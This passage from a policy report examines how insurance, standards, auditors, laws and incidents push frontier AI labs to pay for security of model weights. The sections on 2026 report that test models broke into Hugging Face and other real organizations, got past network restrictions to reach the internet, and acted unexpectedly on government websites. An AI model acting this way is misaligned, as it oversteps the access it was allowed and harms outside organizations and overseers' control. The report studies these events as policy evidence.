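| 2016 | 55.4% |
| 2018 | 36.7% |
| 2020 | 43.4% |
| 2022 | 32.4% |
| 2023 | 14.3% |

Verizon attributes some of the fall in 2023 to the work of moving to a new version of the standard. The figures also make the typical company's security look worse than it was, because on average only 4.5% of controls were missing that year. A company with 42 independent controls, each with a 4.5% chance of failing, would pass all of them only 14% of the time, though a thief may need only one gap. Organizations struggled most with the requirement to test their security regularly, which only 47.6% fully met in 2023.

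### Did the card standard stop thieves?

Verizon investigated nearly 300 card data breaches between 2010 and 2016 and found that none of the victims was fully compliant with the card industry's security standard at the time. If compliance made no difference, and only 11% of companies were compliant at any moment, about 30 of the victims should have been compliant, so chance can't explain why none were.

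Compliance may well have protected companies, but the investigators' method could also have produced the zero. Investigators who know that a thief got in will keep looking until they find a failed control, while an ordinary assessor has no such clue. Vijayan (2015) reports that the PCI council itself argues that fully compliant companies can't be breached, so any breached company must have been noncompliant. Money is also at stake, since Visa may waive its penalties if the investigation finds no violation. An earlier Verizon study gives a more believable estimate. According to IAPP (2010), it found that breached organizations were 50% less likely than average to be compliant.

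The certificates are less reliable than these figures suggest. The retailer Target was officially compliant in 2013 when thieves stole the details of 40 million cards. Rahaman and colleagues built a fake online shop with 35 flaws they could switch on and off, including 29 that a remote scan should find. They hired six scanning companies, which charged $250 to $2,995 a year, and all six certified the shop while it still had major flaws. None of the scanners approved by the council detected an SQL injection flaw, which lets an attacker send commands to a shop's database.

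Rahaman and colleagues also checked 1,203 real shopping sites with a lighter tool of their own, and 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. This may be partly because shops choose and pay their own scanners, so a scanner that fails too many customers can lose them to a more lenient one. If labs chose their own auditors, those auditors would also be tempted to be lenient.

The card networks raised official compliance quickly without special legal powers, and probably made theft somewhat harder. But their security standard, PCI DSS, is designed to stop criminals who want card numbers, and most of its requirements resemble SL1 or SL2 measures. Its success is much better evidence that private pressure can spread basic security than that it can get companies to pay for costly measures.

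### Why the electricity grid gave up on voluntary standards

North American power companies share a connected grid, so a mistake at one can cut off another's customers. After a 1965 blackout left more than 30 million people without electricity, the industry set up the organization now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write voluntary standards. Some companies didn't fully follow the standards, and NERC had no legal power to enforce them.

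Two expert panels warned in the late 1990s that voluntary rules would not be enough once power companies began competing. Congress did not act until after an even larger blackout affected about 50 million people in August 2003. A US-Canadian task force traced it to an Ohio company that had let trees grow too close to its power lines and violated several of NERC's standards. The task force's first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory and punish violations.

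NERC had also asked for this change. Its careful members were paying to prevent blackouts that a careless neighbor could still cause, so a law that bound everyone was in their interest. Under the Energy Policy Act of 2005, the industry still drafts the standards, but a federal commission approves them and NERC can impose fines. The first standards became mandatory in 2007, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

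The first mandatory cybersecurity standards for the electric grid were still weak. They let each company decide which of its assets were critical, and in a NERC survey published in 2009, fewer than a third of companies said they had any. NERC later replaced the companies' judgment with fixed criteria. Labs rely on their own judgment in the same way when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold in their safety frameworks. In 2019, federal auditors still found that the grid standards didn't fully cover leading cybersecurity guidance, as Mitch and colleagues note. By then, though, NERC was imposing substantial fines, including one that year of $10 million against a company for 127 violations of the security standards.

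Fifty million people noticed the 2003 blackout, and engineers could trace its cause. Frontier labs have had no failure that visible, and a theft of model weights that went unnoticed would not give careful labs the same reason to ask for a law.

### Who could play the card networks' part?

Card networks could enforce their standard because a shop needs them far more than they need the shop. They also wanted shops to protect card data, because fraud costs the networks' member banks money. When stolen card details are used for fraud, the banks can often work out which shop leaked them.

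Three kinds of company have something that frontier labs need, but their interests are more mixed.

| Possible enforcer | What it could withhold | Why it might insist on security | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers | Computing power, or a discount on it | An intruder in a lab's systems might reach the provider's own | Labs are among their biggest customers, and some providers own shares in them |
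| Chip suppliers | Scarce chips, or early access to new ones | They could sell chips with security features, and a theft might lead to stricter export rules | Labs could buy other chips |
| Large business customers | Contracts | They want to protect their own data | A stolen model keeps working normally for them |

Cloud providers seem the most promising source of pressure. They own many of the buildings where the weights are kept, so they could inspect those buildings without sending strangers into a lab. They could also charge labs with weak security enough to make them improve it. In the earlier example, a lab lost $640 million on average by buying the security that was best for everyone. If a provider charged that lab 5% more for weak security, on computing power worth $20 billion a year, the lab would pay an extra $1 billion and would do better to improve its security.

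But a cloud provider would have much to lose by trying. Visa could lose one retailer with little effect on its business, but only a handful of labs buy computing power on this scale, and a lab could move its next contract elsewhere. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Google trains its own frontier models. A provider that demanded SL4 would also have to make many of the changes in its own data centers, and would want somebody to pay for them.

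Chip suppliers could build in the features that labs need for SL5, but they have more reason to sell those features than to refuse a customer who doesn't want them. Business customers probably have the weakest motive, since a SOC 2 report already covers what they care about most.

### What an insurer could demand

An insurer can charge a careless lab more or refuse to cover it. It can also inspect the lab before signing, make it bear the first part of any loss, and decline to pay if the lab broke the policy's conditions. But insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that a company has less reason to be careful when someone else will pay for its losses. Insurance improves security only if the insurer's demands outweigh this effect.

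In the earlier Gordon-Loeb example, a theft cost the lab $2 billion and everyone together $50 billion, and the chance of theft was 40% with no extra spending. The table uses the same formula and assumes that insurance covers the whole loss for which the lab is responsible.

| The lab's position | Its best spending on security | Remaining chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Insured for its own $2 billion loss, with the same premium whatever it does | Nothing | 40% |
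| Insured for its own $2 billion loss, with a premium that matches the risk | $150 million | 10% |
| Uninsured and liable for $50 billion, but able to pay only $10 billion | About $400 million | About 4% |
| Insured and liable for $50 billion, with a premium that matches the risk | $950 million | 2% |

If insurance against the lab's own loss is perfectly priced, the lab will spend $150 million on security, the same as it would without insurance. Only liability for other people's losses raises the figure much further. Insurance can then help if the lab is what lawyers call judgment-proof, meaning it can't pay for all the harm it causes. Without insurance, such a lab will ignore the part it can't pay. Anthropic appears to have enough cash to pay a $50 billion claim, so the problem is more serious for smaller labs and for larger disasters.

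At present, a lab has little reason to expect a successful claim from someone harmed by a model stolen from it. Even a victim who could trace an attack to the stolen model would have to prove that the lab had been careless, and persuade a court to hold it responsible for crimes committed by the thief and by whoever used the model. An insurer that expects few successful claims can offer a low premium without asking much about security.

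### What cyber insurance has achieved

Insurers have covered hacking and data breaches since the late 1990s, but their record of encouraging better security is modest. In *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Romanosky and colleagues studied policies that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Many insurers set prices largely by a company's size and industry. Some lacked good loss data and relied on competitors' prices or their own judgment. A company that improved its security might therefore see little change in its premium.

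Insurers became stricter after ransomware attacks caused heavy losses around 2020. By the end of 2021, US prices for cyber insurance had more than doubled in a year, according to the broker Marsh, and many insurers would not cover a company without multifactor login and secure backups. This is probably the best evidence that insurance can force companies to spend on security. But multifactor login and backups are cheap and would fall within RAND's two lowest security levels. Insurers could identify these measures because ransomware produces many claims, while no insurer has a similar record of thefts of frontier model weights.

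The pressure also depends on the insurance market. Cyber insurance prices began to fall again in 2023 as insurers competed for customers, and an insurer that demands much more of its customers than its competitors do then risks losing business. *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge*, a 2021 study by the British think tank RUSI, concluded that insurance had improved security less than policymakers had hoped.

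Insurers also struggle to learn from breaches. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with cyber incidents. They found that companies often let lawyers direct the investigation, and that the lawyers discourage written reports that opponents could use in court. The insurer may then pay for a breach without learning which control failed. A lab whose model weights were stolen would have even more reason for secrecy.

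State-backed cyberattacks are a particular problem for insurance. In 2022 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, told its members to exclude those that seriously damage a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. The theft of a model might not meet that description, but an attack on a power grid using the model could. Premiums for policies with this exclusion would therefore not reflect some of the worst harm that costly security is meant to prevent.

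### Could insurance cover a catastrophe?

Insurers normally combine many small, independent risks, but there are few frontier labs and the losses could be enormous. Suppose an insurer covers six labs, each with a 2% annual chance of a theft that causes $50 billion in damage. Before adding its own costs and profit, it would charge each lab $1 billion a year. A single theft would use up more than eight years of premiums from all six labs, and there is about a 62% chance of at least one theft in the first eight years. The labs also share contractors and software, so one flaw could let thieves into several at once.

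Insurers have been cautious about even ordinary AI risks. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new kinds of AI risk, although one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. A month later, it reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance could still make frontier labs safer under the right conditions. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has a commercial interest in the answer but did not fund the research.

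Trout first asks why companies would take too little care without insurance, since insurers can improve matters only if they do. The article finds several reasons at frontier labs. They are racing for market share, and a lab that pays for safety research shares the benefits with its rivals. A disaster at one lab would damage the reputation of them all, and the founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Whether an insurer corrects these problems depends on the kind of company, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market.

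Trout thinks insurance has the most potential for catastrophes that mainly harm people other than the company's customers, because customers do little to punish the company for them. Theft of model weights largely fits this description. Trout sees much less potential in insurance against faulty products and small losses, because the market already gives companies a reason to avoid them.

Trout therefore recommends a law that requires major AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks that normal policies exclude. A single specialized insurer would cover these risks, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. With no competitor, the insurer couldn't lose a lab to someone with weaker requirements. The law would also ban pure captives, insurers that a company owns and uses only for itself, because a lab that insures itself faces no outside demands.

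A mutual insurer would give each lab a financial stake in its rivals' security. If six labs split a $50 billion loss equally, a theft from one would cost each of the others more than $8 billion. Each lab would have a strong reason to insist that the others improve their security, much as nuclear operators did through their industry body and mutual insurer. This would move the labs closer to the shared-harm game, even if they would otherwise treat a theft as a competitor's problem.

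The mutual would still have trouble setting premiums. Trout's framework mainly concerns accidents. A spy can study a lab's defenses and look for a way around them, so past losses are a poor guide to future ones. Terrorism poses a similar problem for insurers. Many stopped covering it after the September 11 attacks in 2001, and Congress agreed in 2002 to pay part of any very large loss. Public money could persuade insurers to cover labs too, but an insurer that expects the government to pay for the worst losses has less reason to demand security against them.

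Trout doesn't expect labs to set up such a mutual on their own. Insurance seems able to make labs pay for costly security only if the law makes them liable for the harm and requires them to buy cover, in which case much of the pressure comes from the government.

### New auditors and certifiers

Several organizations have started to check AI companies since 2025, though most of them don't check how well a lab protects its weights.

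AIUC launched in July 2025 with a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. A company that sells agents can have an outside auditor test them against the standard, and can then buy insurance against some of the mistakes the agents make. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, has done this. Frequent testing and insurance work well together here because agents make enough mistakes for insurers to learn from. But most of these mistakes are product failures, where Trout expects insurance to add the least.

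The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, published a catalog of AI security controls in 2025 and began a certification program based on it. Like SOC 2, the program mainly helps suppliers reassure business customers.

In January 2026, Brundage started the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of frontier labs but doesn't conduct them. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which measure how far outsiders can trust an audit. Auditors have limited time and access at the lowest level, while at the highest they should be able to detect a company that is actively trying to deceive them. A high assurance level would make a finding of strong or weak security much more credible, but it doesn't mean that the lab is secure.

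Frontier labs mostly use outside evaluators such as METR, which examine particular models or reports and don't issue certificates. The outside audits promised in the White House Accord need not cover weight security, and no public scheme appears to certify that a lab could protect its weights from a state. The SL5 Standard comes closest to providing the requirements for such a scheme, and the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could accredit auditors to check them. Labs would still need a reason to seek certification, such as a cloud provider charging uncertified labs more.

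## What has made labs spend more on security?

In 2026 OpenAI twice halted some training of its newest models, and Anthropic moved about 150 engineers from product work to security and related tasks. No insurer, certifier or industry body appears to have demanded these steps. The pressure more likely came from incidents, laws, governments, staff and customers, but several of these pressures arose within a few months of each other, so it is hard to tell what effect each had.

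### Models that reached outside systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). The models were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their hacking ability. They also compromised part of the company's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

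Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had got into the systems of real organizations. An outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet when it shouldn't have been, and Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

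Meta has also disclosed that a model reached a real organization's systems during testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The April incident involving Anthropic's Mythos Preview was a different kind of failure, in which people gained unauthorized access to a restricted model.

The labs responded to these events, and to the growing abilities of their models, in four main steps.

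| When | Lab | What prompted it | What the lab gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic | A more capable model and wider use of AI agents | Engineers' and researchers' time, most new product features |
| July and August | OpenAI | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that an upcoming model was a dangerous hacker | Two weeks of some training, a longer delay to its largest planned run, computing power for monitoring |
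| July and August | Anthropic | OpenAI's disclosure, then its own incidents | Several weeks of higher-risk training, some hacking tests |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | A model in training reached the internet | Up to 11 days of training and testing its most capable models |

### What the pauses cost OpenAI

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's first response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from doing any research work that involved running code or using tools with internet access, then decided case by case what could restart. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success) on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it published this account on August 18.

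OpenAI wrote that meeting its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave a figure only for monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If those models used half of a lab's computing power, monitoring would raise the lab's total use by about 10%. The lab would need this extra computing power for as long as it kept monitoring, whereas a pause is temporary.

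The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when a model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and used a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI first stopped that training run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on October 1, but some teams may have lost fewer than 11 days because the wider halt started later.

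OpenAI then stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training. They now search a stored copy of the web, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*. OpenAI had teams of its strongest models use hundreds of billions of tokens to attack the new setup, and they found flaws. It says the rule will stay until better safeguards exist, though it can't yet isolate training completely because tests need some outside connections. This training is presumably less realistic for a model that will later browse the live web.

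Other changes will keep taking up OpenAI's time. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says the company reviews a model before moving it from research to use by staff, and again before release. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These sacrifices are real but small compared with the cost of SL4 or SL5. The two pauses lasted 25 days at most. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a lab that loses six months while its rivals lose nothing gives up roughly 14% of its expected earnings. If the loss is proportional to the delay, losing 25 days would cost about 2%. The delay to the largest run would add to this, but OpenAI hasn't said how long it lasted.

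### Were the pauses voluntary?

No law or regulator appears to have ordered OpenAI to stop training. President Trump opposed slowing down, telling reporters that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). OpenAI's rivals were free to keep training. ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, says OpenAI said pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage.

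Still, OpenAI probably wouldn't have paused in July without the Hugging Face incident. Before the incident, it monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring and tightened isolation only after its models had attacked another company.

Anthropic's behavior is better evidence that incidents made the difference. One of its models had broken into a real system in January, and others did so from April onward, but neither Anthropic nor the first two affected organizations it managed to reach had noticed. Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure in July, and it stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs. The weakness was months old by then, so the new factor was Anthropic's knowledge of a rival's failure. Anthropic would probably have found the problem eventually,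 but perhaps only after more break-ins.

OpenAI's own policy also played a part in the first pause. On August 7 the company determined that Astra, an upcoming model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the level at which the framework calls for safeguards during development as well as at release. This is some evidence that a private policy can make a lab accept delays. But OpenAI gave both Astra and the Hugging Face incident as reasons for the pause, so outsiders can't tell whether the policy alone would have been enough.

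The September pause looks more voluntary. Using a public chatbot did far less damage than breaking into a company, but OpenAI stopped much more work over it. OpenAI explained that its safety case, a structured argument that training was safe enough to continue, had assumed the model couldn't reach the internet. The argument no longer held once the model did. A lab that writes down its assumptions has a clear reason to stop when one fails.

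Even in September, OpenAI was under pressure. Condon reports that it announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, and that lawmakers were already pressing labs to slow down. OpenAI would also have looked reckless if it had carried on and another model had attacked someone. The pauses are best described as legally voluntary, but after the incidents labs had more to lose than usual by continuing.

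Rival labs under the same pressure didn't all stop work to the same extent. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's August pause with its competitors' milder steps. By September 1, Anthropic had also paused some work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), which noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "stopping".

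Containment failures create unusually strong pressure on labs to spend on security. Hugging Face noticed the attack and OpenAI could trace it to its own models, so the company responsible was never in doubt. OpenAI's own systems were also damaged. A quiet theft of weights might create none of this pressure, so the pauses are little evidence of what a lab would do to prevent one. Some of the new controls, such as tighter limits on network traffic, do help with both problems.

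### Spending before an incident

Anthropic's work in the spring of 2026 comes closer to costly security for model weights. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company says that its security team began a company-wide effort in early April that took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

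Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems holding model weights or customer data. It also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default and made internal services verify one another's identity. These measures strengthen protection against insiders and thieves, but they fall short of the hardware limits and isolated networks that RAND associates with the highest security levels.

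If the 150 engineers each cost $500,000 a year and spent three months on this work, their time would have cost about $19 million. The lost product features probably cost Anthropic more.

Anthropic says it acted because its exposure was growing faster than its defenses. Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, and Anthropic was using many more AI agents internally. The company doesn't cite the unauthorized access to Mythos Preview that month as a reason. If this account is right, a lab gave up product work and some research to protect its weights before any law or known theft forced it to.

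The account warrants caution for two reasons. Anthropic published it on August 31, a month after admitting that its models had broken into other organizations, when it had a strong reason to show how careful it had been. The work also protected Anthropic's most valuable asset and its customers' data, so the company may have bought only the security that served its own interests. The episode shows that a lab's own interest can justify a few months of disruption when it fears attack, but a permanent slowdown of research would require a much stronger reason.

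The effort also failed to prevent the next problem, in which Anthropic's models reached the internet during safety tests run by outside partners. Anthropic concedes that it gave too little attention to safety tests, especially those run by partners. A lab that chooses its own priorities can spend heavily on security and still leave a gap that harms outsiders.

### What the new laws require

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law covering security at frontier labs.

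| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately | Publish and follow a framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | Similar to California's |
| Reporting | Under the Code, within five days for serious breaches, including theft of weights | Within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death or injury | Within 72 hours |
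| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Status | Enforceable since August 2, 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Only the EU law directly requires labs to protect their models. The duty applies to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The law doesn't specify what counts as adequate protection. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, asks each lab to name the attackers its defenses should stop, including outside criminals and insiders. A draft from March 2025 called for at least SL3 on RAND's scale, but the final version doesn't set a level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. Meta refused but must still obey the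 Act.

California's reporting rule doesn't cover the theft that costly security is mainly meant to prevent. A lab that discovers a foreign state has copied its weights doesn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless someone has been hurt. The EU Code's rule is more useful because it requires labs to report a breach even if no one has been hurt.

The fines also differ greatly in size. In the earlier example, buying the security that was best for everyone left the lab $640 million worse off on average. California would have to prove more than 640 violations, at $1 million each, to make skipping that security unprofitable. An EU fine could reach $1.2 billion for a lab with $40 billion in annual sales, but the lab would still expect to gain from skipping the security unless it thought the chance of the maximum fine was above 53%. The European Commission can also restrict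 a model's sale in the EU, which might worry a lab more than a fine.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

Before these laws, a lab that ignored its own safety framework risked mainly its reputation. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it. If a lab's framework requires two people to approve every transfer of model weights but the lab lets one person do it alone, California's attorney general can seek a fine, even though the law never mentions two-person approval. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a lab is following its framework, unless the lab made them reasonably and in good faith. It protects certain employees who report violations, which matters because outsiders can rarely see a lab's security for themselves.

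The lab still decides what to promise, and it can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A law like this would therefore have let Anthropic turn its strongest security requirement into a recommendation. It would only have stopped Anthropic from ignoring the requirement while it was still in the framework.

Vague wording can also let a company avoid its security commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework called for. OpenAI replied that the passage was ambiguous and that the framework required the safeguards only for models that could also act independently for long periods. No company, including OpenAI, appears to have been penalized under SB 53.

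Labs can also put their more ambitious promises in a separate document from the one they write to comply with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* addresses legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework describes the company's own approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for California. A company that risks a fine for missing a goal will hesitate to publish a difficult one, so the enforceable document may contain the weaker promises.

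The laws have clearly changed what labs write about their security, but it is harder to see whether they have changed the security itself. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards under its own policy before any of these duties applied, and OpenAI began restricting its research in July 2026, before the EU could fine anyone. A duty to publish seems most likely to help with moderate security, by making a lab finish the controls it has already promised, but it gives a lab no reason to promise SL4.

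### The first enforcement test

The EU is the first to test its rules on the labs' 2026 incidents. In October the Commission's AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing that report, adds that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Regulators' power to demand answers has already got them more information than the labs had chosen to publish, at little cost to the labs.

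Formal investigations may follow in December or January, according to people familiar with the plans. The Commission says it has only sent requests and is still studying the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The companies have a serious legal defense, because the AI Act exempts research. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that people familiar with the plans think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but that lawyers dispute that the law reaches that far. The dispute also matters for theft, because a lab may use its most valuable model internally for months before selling it, and a law that applied only at release would not cover the weights during that time.

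### Government without compulsion

The US federal government has relied mostly on cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let a government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test major models before and after release. Other labs have since made similar agreements. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

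The labs might have missed those flaws without CAISI's help, so the agreements have probably improved security. But fixing a flaw in a product takes little time and pleases customers. CAISI mainly tests what models can do and how easily someone can misuse them. Testing a model through its normal interface doesn't show whether a spy could copy its weights from a data center.

Trump's executive order of June 2026 also relies on cooperation. It provides for government review of new models before release, with a shorter review period than earlier plans proposed. Labs lose few sales to a short review, so they have less reason to refuse it, but officials also have less time to find problems. Even a long review just before release would come too late to add secure chips or a shielded building.

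The White House can be more forceful. According to a PBS headline beside its report *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, Anthropic disabled a new model after a security directive from the White House. This kind of pressure can hurt a lab because withdrawing a model costs it sales. But the pressure is unpredictable, and a lab can't plan a data center around directives that may never come.

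Intelligence agencies can help labs justify larger security budgets by telling them who is trying to steal from them. In the earlier Gordon-Loeb example, the lab thought it had a 40% chance of theft without extra security and spent $150 million. If a briefing convinced it that the chance was 80%, the best amount for the lab to spend would rise to about $233 million. The best amount for society was $950 million even at the lower risk. Better information can correct a lab's estimate of the threat, but it doesn't make the lab count other people's losses.

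### Staff and customers

More than 1,200 lab employees signed a statement in July 2026 calling for better coordination on the pace of AI development. Anthropic says the signatories included some of its senior leaders and many of its staff. By the end of August, the company was publicly asking for a "lawful, verifiable, effective" way to coordinate the industry's pace.

Employees can have great power over a lab. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to resign unless the board brought back Altman, and within days it did. Signing a statement in favor of coordination, like the one in July, risks much less than threatening to resign over a specific demand, and it doesn't require any one lab to act alone. Employees may also hesitate to push for strong security because many own shares in their lab and they would have to work with the slow approvals and restricted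 tools it brings. The July statement may have made it easier for executives to support a slowdown, but the Hugging Face disclosure came in the same month, so the statement's separate effect can't be measured.

Customers have put less pressure on labs to secure model weights. The best-known procurement dispute of 2026, between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, was about what the military could use Claude for. It could have discouraged labs from setting usage limits that a large customer dislikes. Government buyers could require SL4 for sensitive work, but that requirement might not cover a lab's main research systems.

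After the July incidents, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a list of practices, including isolated test environments and live monitoring. These partners have a strong reason to agree because only Anthropic can give them the access they need, whereas few customers have that much leverage when they demand better security from a frontier lab.

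### Should governments compel labs to pay?

RAND's researchers expected government-enforced standards to achieve the strongest compliance of their four approaches, but also to impose the greatest burden. Opponents of mandatory standards worry about who would bear that burden, whether foreign rivals would benefit, and whether the rules would still make sense after a few years.

Fixed costs fall hardest on small companies. A $1 billion secure facility would take 2% of annual sales at a company with $50 billion in sales, but 50% at one with $2 billion. eWeek similarly notes that OpenAI's monitoring raises the cost of entering the market. Legislators can exempt small companies. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

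Exempting small companies solves the problem only if their models are less dangerous. Thieves care about what a model can do, not how much its owner earns, so there is no good security reason to exempt a small company whose model a hostile state would badly want. Governments could instead let such companies rent space in a shared secure facility, though somebody would still have to build one.

Trump's main objection to slowing down is that the United States would lose its lead over China. This is a strong argument against some rules but a weak one against protecting weights, because theft can also end a lead. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab is 12 months ahead of a foreign rival and has a 40% chance of losing its model to that rival, which would wipe out the lead. Its expected lead is 7.2 months. If strong security cut the chance of theft to 10%, the expected lead would grow unless the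 security slowed the lab by four months or more. The benefit would be smaller if the rival could catch up through distillation anyway. Containment rules are harder to defend this way, since they may slow a lab without preventing theft.

The most serious objection is probably that rules go out of date quickly. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained the power to fine frontier labs more than five years later. OpenAI went from tighter isolation to a ban on live internet access during training in about three months. A law that listed the right controls in July would have been out of date by October. Thresholds based on computing power also go out of date, because labs learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations.

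Legislators can keep security rules from going out of date by requiring a result, such as resistance to a certain kind of attacker, and leaving a regulator to update the details. However, broad duties are harder to enforce. The EU's requirement of "adequate" protection will not go out of date, but a lab can argue for years about what "adequate" means.

Labs increasingly ask for binding rules. OpenAI wants governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it also says that structured safety documents "should be required" before a lab continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. These requests deserve some suspicion, because large companies sometimes support rules that their smaller competitors can't afford. But the head-start game also predicts such requests, because a lab that would lose ground if it alone paid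 for security can sincerely want a law that makes its rivals pay too.
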